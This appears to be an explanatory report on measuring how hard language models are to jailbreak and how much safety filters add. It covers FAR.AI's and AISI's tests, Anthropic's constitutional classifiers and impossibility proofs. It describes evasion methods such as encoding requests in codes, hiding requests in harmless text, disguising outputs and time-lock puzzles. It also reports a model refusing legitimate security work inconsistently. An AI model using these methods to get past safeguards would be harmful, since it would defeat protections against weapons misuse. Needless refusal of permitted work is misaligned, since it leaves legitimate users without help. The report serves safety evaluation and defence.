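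Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds once in a million tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the success rate has gone from −6 to −4, so its size has fallen by a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60.

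Jones and colleagues tried this with machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed badly. Forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

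They also forecast the chance that at least one of many different requests succeeds. This uses the repetition formula with a separate probability for each request:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The result can be high even when every single probability is low.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without drawing thousands of answers. That probability understates the risk, because a model can express the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they drew repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. The forecasts were right three times in four about when the highest probability would exceed 50 per cent.

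Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to measure the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it, draw answers from that version, and correct for the difference:

estimate = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × P(answer | original) ÷ P(answer | unsafe version)

For example, suppose that 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. Each harmful answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the original's estimated failure rate is one in 10,000. If the developer drew 500 answers from the original instead, it would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no failures. On the five models in the table, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's parameters, which developers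 have but outside testers of closed models usually don't. Angell and colleagues haven't yet tried it on models that reason before answering.

Better measurements don't help if the test lacks the most dangerous kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast by Jones and colleagues to real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, and measured the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They show mathematically that this happens when rare, risky prompts are missing from the test, because the forecast then reflects only the ordinary ones. The same problem would affect forecasts of much more serious outputs, such as instructions for a weapon. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones and that attackers wouldn't adapt, but attackers do adapt.

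Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to predict. In a game where a small model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2. They have tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer.

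### Would a deterministic model solve the problem?

Developers can remove the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word. In principle, each request then gets one fixed answer, so repeating the request is pointless. In the table above, Llama 3.1 8B answered 74 per cent of the requests at least once in 10,000 tries with the random draw, but only 1.6 per cent, or five requests, when it always chose the most likely word.

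But those five requests would now succeed every time. An attacker whose request fails can also reword it, and the new version has its own fixed answer, which the developer doesn't know without running it. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.1 per cent, because the developer still doesn't know which prompts people will write.

Models on a company's servers can also vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a computer starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which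 it adds numbers. The group size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can slightly change a model's probabilities. When two words are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Thinking Machines sent the same harmless question to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The company then rewrote the calculations so that the results no longer depended on how many requests were processed together, and all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

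Larsen's results suggest that such variation can affect refusals. At temperature zero, between 5 and 12 per cent of his requests still got different results across five runs, depending on the model. Some of this variation came from the AI model that judged the answers. For one Qwen model, at least 9 of the 81 changes occurred because the judge rated identical texts differently.

### Inconsistent refusals in security work

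Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the same inconsistency in legitimate work. The internet security company used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in more than fifty of its own code repositories. This version lacked the additional safeguards of Anthropic's public models, but it still refused some requests. It declined to search one project for vulnerabilities, then did the same research on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case it found and confirmed several serious bugs but refused to write a program demonstrating them, then gave a different answer when the request was framed differently. Cloudflare also found that the same request could get different results on different runs.

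Cloudflare concludes that these refusals are real but too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary, and that capable cybersecurity models need further safeguards before general release. It doesn't report how often the model changed its answer, so its account shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is. Making the model deterministic would remove the differences between identical runs, but its answers could still change with a new framing or a changed environment.

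## How much effort, skill and money does a jailbreak take?

Cloudflare ran into inconsistent refusals while doing ordinary security work, but someone who means to misuse a model looks for gaps in its refusals deliberately. A developer that can't close every gap can still make them slow and expensive to find. Researchers measure this difficulty by the share of requests the model answers, the number of attempts, the hours of expert work or the dollars spent, and a model that resists well by one measure may not by another.

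### What each measure leaves out

The most common measure of how well a jailbreak works is the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that it gets the model to answer. This rate doesn't measure the attacker's effort, skill or money. A jailbreak that works on 80 per cent of requests may have taken five minutes to find on an online forum or a month of research to develop. The rate also depends on which requests the testers chose and how strictly they judged the answers.

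Counting attempts accounts for persistence, but an attempt can be anything from a single line to a long conversation. Sending a thousand messages with a script can also take less effort than writing ten by hand.

Measuring a jailbreak in expert hours accounts for both skill and labour, which suits attacks that somebody has to invent. But the figure depends on who does the work, because it leaves out what a specialist already learned from, say, breaking ten earlier models. It also depends on luck, and a single trial isn't enough to tell how much.

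Dollar figures make it easy to compare models, or to compare the price of a jailbreak with what the misuse would be worth. But they include only the costs that the testers decided to count. Testers may count the developer's charge for each request but not the labor of building the attack tools.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, combine success and effort by treating the search as a waiting time. Their automated attacker gets up to ten strategies for each forbidden task and up to ten messages per strategy. If S is the number of the first strategy that works, the chance that the attacker has succeeded by strategy s is

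D(s) = P(S ≤ s)

Plotted against s, this is called a discovery curve, and it rises early for a fragile model. To get a single number, Talokar and colleagues add up the curve over the whole budget. They call the sum restricted mean jailbreak discovery:

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

Suppose an attacker eventually jailbreaks each of two models on 80 per cent of tasks. On the first model, every success comes with the first strategy, so the sum is 10 × 0.8 = 8. On the second, the share rises by 8 percentage points with each of the ten strategies, so the sum is 4.4. The lower sum reflects that the second model took much more work to jailbreak, even though the final success rates are the same.

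The same approach gives the chance that a strategy works after all the earlier ones have failed. In practice the returns diminish, so the repetition formula from the previous section, which assumes this chance is the same for every task and strategy, does not describe the whole curve. Talokar and colleagues tested Qwen3-Next as an agent (a model that can use software tools) on 44 forbidden scenarios and scored how fully it carried out each task. The average score was 35 out of 100 when the attacker made one plain request, 68 with five strategies and 73 with ten.

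They also used the method to compare attacks in seven languages. Earlier work had found that chatbots were easier to jailbreak in languages with little training text, but this was not consistently true for agents.

RMJD doesn't account for differences in the resources each strategy takes, and it leaves out any jailbreak that the attacker would have found just after the budget ran out.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

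FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measured the cost of a jailbreak in dollars (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The tests took place in two separate weeks in June and July 2026.

The researchers collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of their own. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice.

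They tried the combinations on forbidden requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them openly harmful. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, without stating a purpose.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested them in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of a domain's requests (54 of the 72), so a jailbreak could count as universal while failing in four of the five domains.

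| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000, if one exists |

The expert had half as many combinations as the random set, so the raw counts understate the value of skill. About 6 per cent of the random combinations and 77 per cent of the expert's were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with about 2 and 46 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert didn't tailor the combinations to any model, and gained this advantage just from knowing which techniques to include or leave out. However, Timm and colleagues found that the expert's combinations did best on the same models and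 domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Biology was also the domain where the companies' systems most often blocked plain requests before the model answered. They blocked at least 80 per cent of biology requests on every model but no cyber requests on Grok or Gemini, which suggests that separate safety filters explain much of the difference between domains. Defences can also improve in one domain alone. The expert had found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and found none for Grok 4.5, but found a similar or greater number for Grok 4.5 in every other domain.

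The researchers also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak, to imitate a user who keeps asking. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Repeating a request ten times was far less effective than using a good combination of jailbreak techniques.

An AI model judged whether the answers were specific, relevant and detailed enough to act on, but nobody checked whether they were accurate. When the researchers compared the model's verdicts with human ones on 600 examples, they found that it had counted 2 per cent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 24 per cent of the successes. The counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If those error rates held throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent, below the threshold.

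FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. To meet it, a model must withstand the known techniques and any easily found combination of them, so that none reliably produces practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard with defences their competitors already use and have described publicly. A model that falls short is behind the state of the art, but one that meets the standard may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

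FAR.AI intends to update the ranking with each major release, and the July results may already be out of date. The security company F5 uses a different method, but its August report, *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), fits FAR.AI's results, with Claude Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In F5's newer *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, however, Grok 4.7 is third and Claude Fable 5.1 is seventh. SpaceXAI may have greatly improved its safeguards in a few months, though F5's ranking can't show whether Grok 4.7 would withstand FAR.AI's attacks.

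### Estimating a cost when nobody finds a jailbreak

The figures of $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so it must have spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 to find 63. But an attacker needs only one, and ten slight variations on the same idea are hardly ten separate finds. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, of what someone would spend before finding the first:

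cost ≈ price per request × combinations tried × requests per combination

Attackers can save a lot of money by testing each combination briefly and fully testing only those that pass. Suppose one combination in 50 is universal, a request costs 5 cents, and confirming a universal jailbreak takes 103 requests, the number in FAR.AI's calculation. Testing 50 combinations in full would take 5,150 requests and cost about $258. If the attacker first tries each combination on eight requests, and runs the other 95 only on the 10% that pass, the average falls to 17.5 requests per combination and the total cost to about $44.

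FAR.AI's estimate also corrects for jailbreaks that closely resemble one another. Excluding biology, the estimate ranges by domain from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro if the attacker screens combinations in this way. Without the screening, the ranges are $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes jailbreaking look easier than these estimates do. It puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, while the estimate for a first jailbreak there is $206. It also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, since a jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count, and none was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

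FAR.AI had no successes against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate an average cost per success and used the rule of three from the previous section instead. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the researchers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations of this kind are universal. An attacker drawing from the same pool would have to try more than 333 on average to find one. FAR.AI multiplied this minimum by the cost of testing each combination and got a lower limit of $14,200 for the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

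This limit depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as on how strong the models are. If ten times as many combinations had failed, the limit for the same model would be about ten times higher. The limit is the same $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including for biology on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost varies more than a hundredfold therefore compares a measured cost with a statistical limit. For an attacker who skips the screening, the limit is only 15 to 20 times the cost of breaking Grok 4.5. The order of the models is more reliable because it stayed the same under every assumption FAR.AI tried.

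The limit also applies only to attackers who search as FAR.AI did. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and leave out the cost of building it. The test also excluded adaptive methods, in which the attacker repeatedly queries the model and adjusts the attack according to its responses. These methods cost much more per attack, and FAR.AI couldn't afford to run them across hundreds of combinations and requests. FAR.AI notes that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that these models resist ready-made techniques, but weak evidence that they would resist a skilled attacker who adapts.

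### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by having skilled specialists pose as attackers and adapt their attacks. They work with the cooperation of the leading companies and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they had found one for every system they had tested.

AISI's threshold differs from FAR.AI's. AISI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works across a range of malicious requests and the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI mostly doesn't name the models. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, gave further times for another unnamed model in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported a result from spring 2026.

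| Model | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| Unnamed model in Davies's talk | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |

The time needed for a jailbreak rose about fortyfold, from 10 minutes for the earlier model to more than seven hours for the later one. AISI attributes such progress to additional layers of safeguards and faster repair of weaknesses. The work also differed, since the expert broke the earlier model with a flaw that was already public but had to develop a new attack for the later one.

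Progress can be narrow. By Davies's figures, the same model took about 30 times as long to break for biological misuse as for other harms. Developers have focused much of their effort on biology, and AISI suggests that a subject with fewer harmless uses may also be easier to defend without blocking legitimate work. Davies also reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

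More capable models aren't automatically harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

The jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 about two months later, in the week of 29 June, and found no universal jailbreak in any domain with its 1,500 combinations. OpenAI had updated its safeguards several times after AISI's test, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. The updates may have removed the vulnerability, or FAR.AI's fixed attacks may have been too weak to find it. If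 the attacks were too weak, six hours of an expert's time, or $1,200 at an assumed $200 an hour, produced a jailbreak that $14,200 of random search probably would not find.

AISI's times are rough guides, because each one describes what one team did with one model. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But in February 2026 it announced that it had developed an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so automated search can replace some expert labour. The times also measure only how long it takes to get the model to comply, not whether a novice could understand or use the answers.

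### Finding a jailbreak and using one

All these figures measure the cost of finding a jailbreak. Using one that somebody else has found can cost almost nothing. A user who copies a working jailbreak from a forum pays for the request and needs no particular skill. If N people share a jailbreak, each of them in effect pays

cost per person = cost of finding ÷ N + cost of using

At the same assumed rate of $200 an hour, a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours cost $1,400 to find. If 1,000 people use it, that works out to $1.40 per person. The high cost of finding a jailbreak therefore protects a model against casual users only until someone publishes it.

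Publishing a jailbreak also helps the developer, who can see it and block it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of well-known jailbreaks to work less well because providers patch them, so they wrote a new version of each one based on the same idea. Their results on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that a patch against particular wording can leave the underlying weakness in place. The next attacker then has to do some work, but much less than the person who had the idea. A developer that fixes the general weakness makes jailbreaking harder for everyone who would have built on it.

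An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may be able to use it for longer, since the developer has to discover it from the attacker's activity. Secrecy makes little difference with an open-weight model, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, and even a published jailbreak works on those copies indefinitely.

Many attackers, including the man who wants ransomware, need only a narrow jailbreak. FAR.AI's and AISI's figures don't measure how much effort, skill or money a narrow jailbreak takes. It can't take more than a universal jailbreak that covers the same request, and it may take much less.

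A jailbreak that takes seven hours would probably stop a casual user. It would barely delay a group that expects to spend a year acquiring materials and equipment for a weapon, provided that one of its members had the skill or the group could buy it. AISI claims only that strong safeguards can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare.

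### How much ability a jailbroken model loses

A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse, a loss of ability that researchers call the jailbreak tax. Some jailbreaks hide the request in a code the model has to decode, and others surround it with long instructions. If the loss were large, developers could be somewhat reassured, because attackers who got past the safeguards would end up with a weaker model.

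The first measurements suggested that jailbreaking could make a model's answers much worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, tested Llama 3.1 models that had been given extra training to refuse ordinary test questions, such as school mathematics. These questions had known answers, so the researchers could mark the jailbroken models' responses. Some jailbreaks reduced the models' usefulness by up to 91 per cent, while others did almost no damage. The jailbreaks that succeeded most often weren't consistently the most or the least damaging. The largest of the three models, with 405 billion parameters, lost at least as much usefulness as the smaller ones.

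Newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers who had worked against Anthropic's real safeguards. The researchers used five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences. They asked each question in ten different ways and kept the best-scoring way for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

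They measured the loss relative to the model's normal score:

loss = (normal score − jailbroken score) ÷ normal score

A model that normally gets 80 per cent of the answers right and 60 per cent when jailbroken has lost 25 per cent of its normal score. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent. Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7 per cent. Even when jailbroken, it beat the normal scores of Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model, on all five sets of questions.

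The difference comes partly from codes. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a code, and the transcripts showed that Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. A small model can't answer a question it can't decode. Jailbreaks without codes reduced the larger models' performance only slightly. Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce performance more, whether or not they used a code.

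Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search technique from AISI, reduced the strongest model's performance by only 2 per cent. Among its attacks, those that got past Anthropic's safety filter most easily reduced performance no more than the others did, so developers can't assume that a stronger filter will force attackers to accept worse answers. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks significantly reducing a model's ability when arguing that the model is safe.

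Multiple-choice scores understate how much ability a model loses when jailbroken, because a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. This matters most for Haiku 4.5 and less for Opus 4.6, whose jailbroken scores were close to its normal ones on four of the five sets. All the models in the study are Anthropic's, and other companies' models might lose more or less.

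The loss also depends on the type of task. Averaged over all the models, it was 12 per cent on the questions that relied most on recall and nearly 22 per cent on those that needed the most reasoning. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave an agentic task to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. A selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 per cent on average, possibly because small errors accumulate over many steps. A jailbroken model may therefore recall facts almost as well as before but be noticeably worse at planning and carrying out a long cyberattack, at least with the more cumbersome jailbreaks.

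## How much do separate safety filters add, and what do they cost?

A separate safety filter can block a model's answer even when a user has got past the model's refusals. The filter can be much smaller and cheaper than the model, because it only has to recognise forbidden material, not produce it. A developer can also retrain the filter without changing the model. Anthropic has described two generations of its filters in detail, including what happened when it paid people to attack them.

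### How Anthropic built its filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters named after a "constitution", a written list of what they should block and what they should let through. The chemical weapons version forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals and permits school chemistry and facts about household products.

A filter needs many examples to learn from. The researchers had a model without refusal training write requests and answers for every category on the list. They then translated and reworded these examples, and disguised some with known jailbreak techniques, so that the filter would learn to recognise forbidden content in unusual forms. They also added harmless conversations written by contractors so that it would learn what to allow. When a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule to the list and generate more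 examples.

The system has two filters, both retrained versions of Claude. The input filter reads the user's message. The output filter reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The output filter has to check during writing because users read the answer as it appears. The input filter also blocks requests for encoded answers, which the output filter might not be able to read.

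### The first red team

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the filters through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-hunting programmes. They estimate from usage logs that the roughly 183 active participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on it, with a possible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

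None of the 113 reports the attackers submitted had answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report had answers to more than five. Much of the attackers' success was due to how the answers were scored. Some attackers had reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points for their length.

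One report looked like a complete success until the researchers found a bug in their software, which had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output filter correctly raised an alarm.

To see how much each safeguard contributed, Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the red team's prompts with different safeguards in place.

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
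| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

Even the model without safeguards gave a harmful answer to only 16 per cent of the prompts, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much. Refusal training hardly helped against these prompts.

The researchers also argue that an attacker who gets only some of the answers may still be unable to complete a process that needs all of them. Their best red-teamer got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process would get all ten about 0.6 per cent of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from other sources.

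These filters were too strict to use. They refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, because Anthropic had put resistance to jailbreaks ahead of everything else. For a second version, which covered only chemical weapons, the researchers used a smaller model and a longer list of permitted content. They tested it with automated jailbreaks that used techniques missing from the filters' training. The filters cut the attack success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. They refused an extra 0.38 per cent of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19, but the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. They also added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model.

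Sharma and colleagues therefore showed that one set of filters could withstand a large red team and that another was practical to run, but they didn't show that any single set had both qualities.

### A cheaper successor

In later tests, people attacked filters that Anthropic had tuned to refuse very little. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that four of the resulting jailbreaks got answers to all eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The attackers estimated that these jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find. Filters of the same design had withstood thousands of hours of attacks when they refused nearly half of all traffic.

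Some attackers had scattered a forbidden request through a longer harmless text, where the input filter missed it. Others had got the model to disguise its answer, which looked harmless to an output filter that had no access to the request. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 per cent on a difficult science test, but only 32 per cent under one such attack and 49 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues take the difference between the two attacks as a sign that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

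They replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. This made jailbreaks harder to find but increased the computation needed by half. To reduce it, they first screened exchanges with a filter that uses little computation and passed only suspicious ones to the stronger filter. The first filter can raise many false alarms because an alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal.

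The final version replaces the cheap filter with a probe, the kind of tool that Ye and colleagues used to study how models tell one piece of text from another. At every token, the model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, a. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here w stands for the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the list a anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's computation at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter. They average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word doesn't stop a harmless answer.

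When the probe's score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5 per cent of traffic, the system also runs a separate filter and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × filter's score

Red teams attacked all four designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) |
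|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter reading request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then strong filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. It found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four, but a single success is weak evidence. If the final design were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of producing one or none. The results provide no evidence of a difference between the final design and the two before it.

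A paid programme can also miss jailbreaks that other attackers find. Participants found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions past the third design, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The saving in computing is much clearer. If the oldest design adds roughly the 24 per cent that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest adds less than 1 per cent.

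Cunningham and colleagues also contrast their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the earlier 0.38 per cent. But their own copy of the oldest design refused only 0.073 per cent of requests, so the new design seems to account for little of that drop. The 0.05 per cent rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic and covers all refusals, justified or not. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500 of them. Scientists would receive a disproportionate share of these refusals, because the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate filters did. If every refusal fell in a field that makes up 1 per cent of traffic, the service would refuse 5 per cent of that field's requests.

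### When layers multiply

An attack on a guarded model has to get past both the refusals and the filter:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses, given that the model fails)

If a model answers 5 per cent of attacks and a filter misses 2 per cent, together they let through 0.1 per cent (5 per cent of 2 per cent), provided the filter is no more likely to miss the attacks the model answers than any others. But the same disguise may get an attack past both safeguards. If the model answers every attack that the filter misses, 2 per cent get through, which is 20 times as many.

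Most cases lie in between. With a and b for the two failure rates and ρ for the correlation between the failures, the combined rate is

ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the rate in this example from 0.1 to about 0.4 per cent.

These rates are averages, so an attacker who keeps using a disguise that works on both layers may get through nearly every time.

There is some reason to expect Anthropic's filters to fail on the same prompts as the model, since Anthropic made them from Claude. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the input filter let through about one in seven of the prompts that had worked on the model (2 per cent out of 14). The output filter then let through a quarter of those (0.5 per cent out of 2). It was still well worth having, but it stopped well short of the 98 per cent that someone might have expected.

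Cunningham and colleagues scored about 7,000 red-team exchanges with two separate filters of different sizes and with the probe, to measure how closely the scores agreed. The two filters ranked the exchanges more alike than the larger filter and the probe did. Combining the larger filter with the probe also reduced attack success much more than combining it with the smaller filter. All three were trained on similar examples, so the difference is probably because the filters read the text while the probe reads the model's internal activity. Adding a safeguard that works differently therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind.

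### What a filter cannot guarantee

Better filters can close particular gaps, but some theoretical results limit what any filter can do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge a text by its meaning. Its argument starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs lock up people's files for ransom and others don't, so no filter can correctly detect this behaviour in every program a model might write.

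Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. Glukhov and colleagues accept this, but point out that decades of work on virus detection haven't produced a reliable general method.

Their own proof covers answers of limited length, so it comes closer to real systems. It concerns a user who tells the model to write its answer in a code. A forbidden text is still forbidden in code, because the user can turn it back. The proof rests on two conditions:

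- The model can apply any code that the user describes.
- The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which code the user has.

For any harmless-looking answer, there is some cipher that would turn a forbidden text into that answer. The filter can't detect whether the user has that cipher, so if it must never let a forbidden text through, it has to block every answer.

Real filters can partly avoid this result. A filter that reads the request along with the answer may detect the user's instructions for the code, and a developer can set it to block whatever it can't read. Models also make mistakes when they write in complicated codes, which is one reason for the low scores on the science test. A filter could still be right about nearly every message people actually send, even though the proof rules out one that is always right.

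A user can build something harmful out of permitted parts, and better filtering of individual conversations would not prevent this. Ransomware and legitimate backup software, for instance, both contain a function that encrypts files. Someone who knows how the parts fit together could ask for each one in a separate conversation, and none of the requests or answers would break a rule. This takes some expertise, so filters still obstruct a novice more than a programmer. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, control who has access, and monitor what users do over time.

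*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that are weaker than the model they guard. Filters normally are weaker, because one as large as the model would double the computation and would itself need guarding. The paper's main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. An attacker locks a forbidden request inside such a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter has to accept or reject the prompt too soon to find out what the puzzle contains.

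An attacker can disguise the puzzle as a harmless request. People can word such a request in many ways, and the attacker's choice of wording can encode the puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell such a message from an ordinary one.

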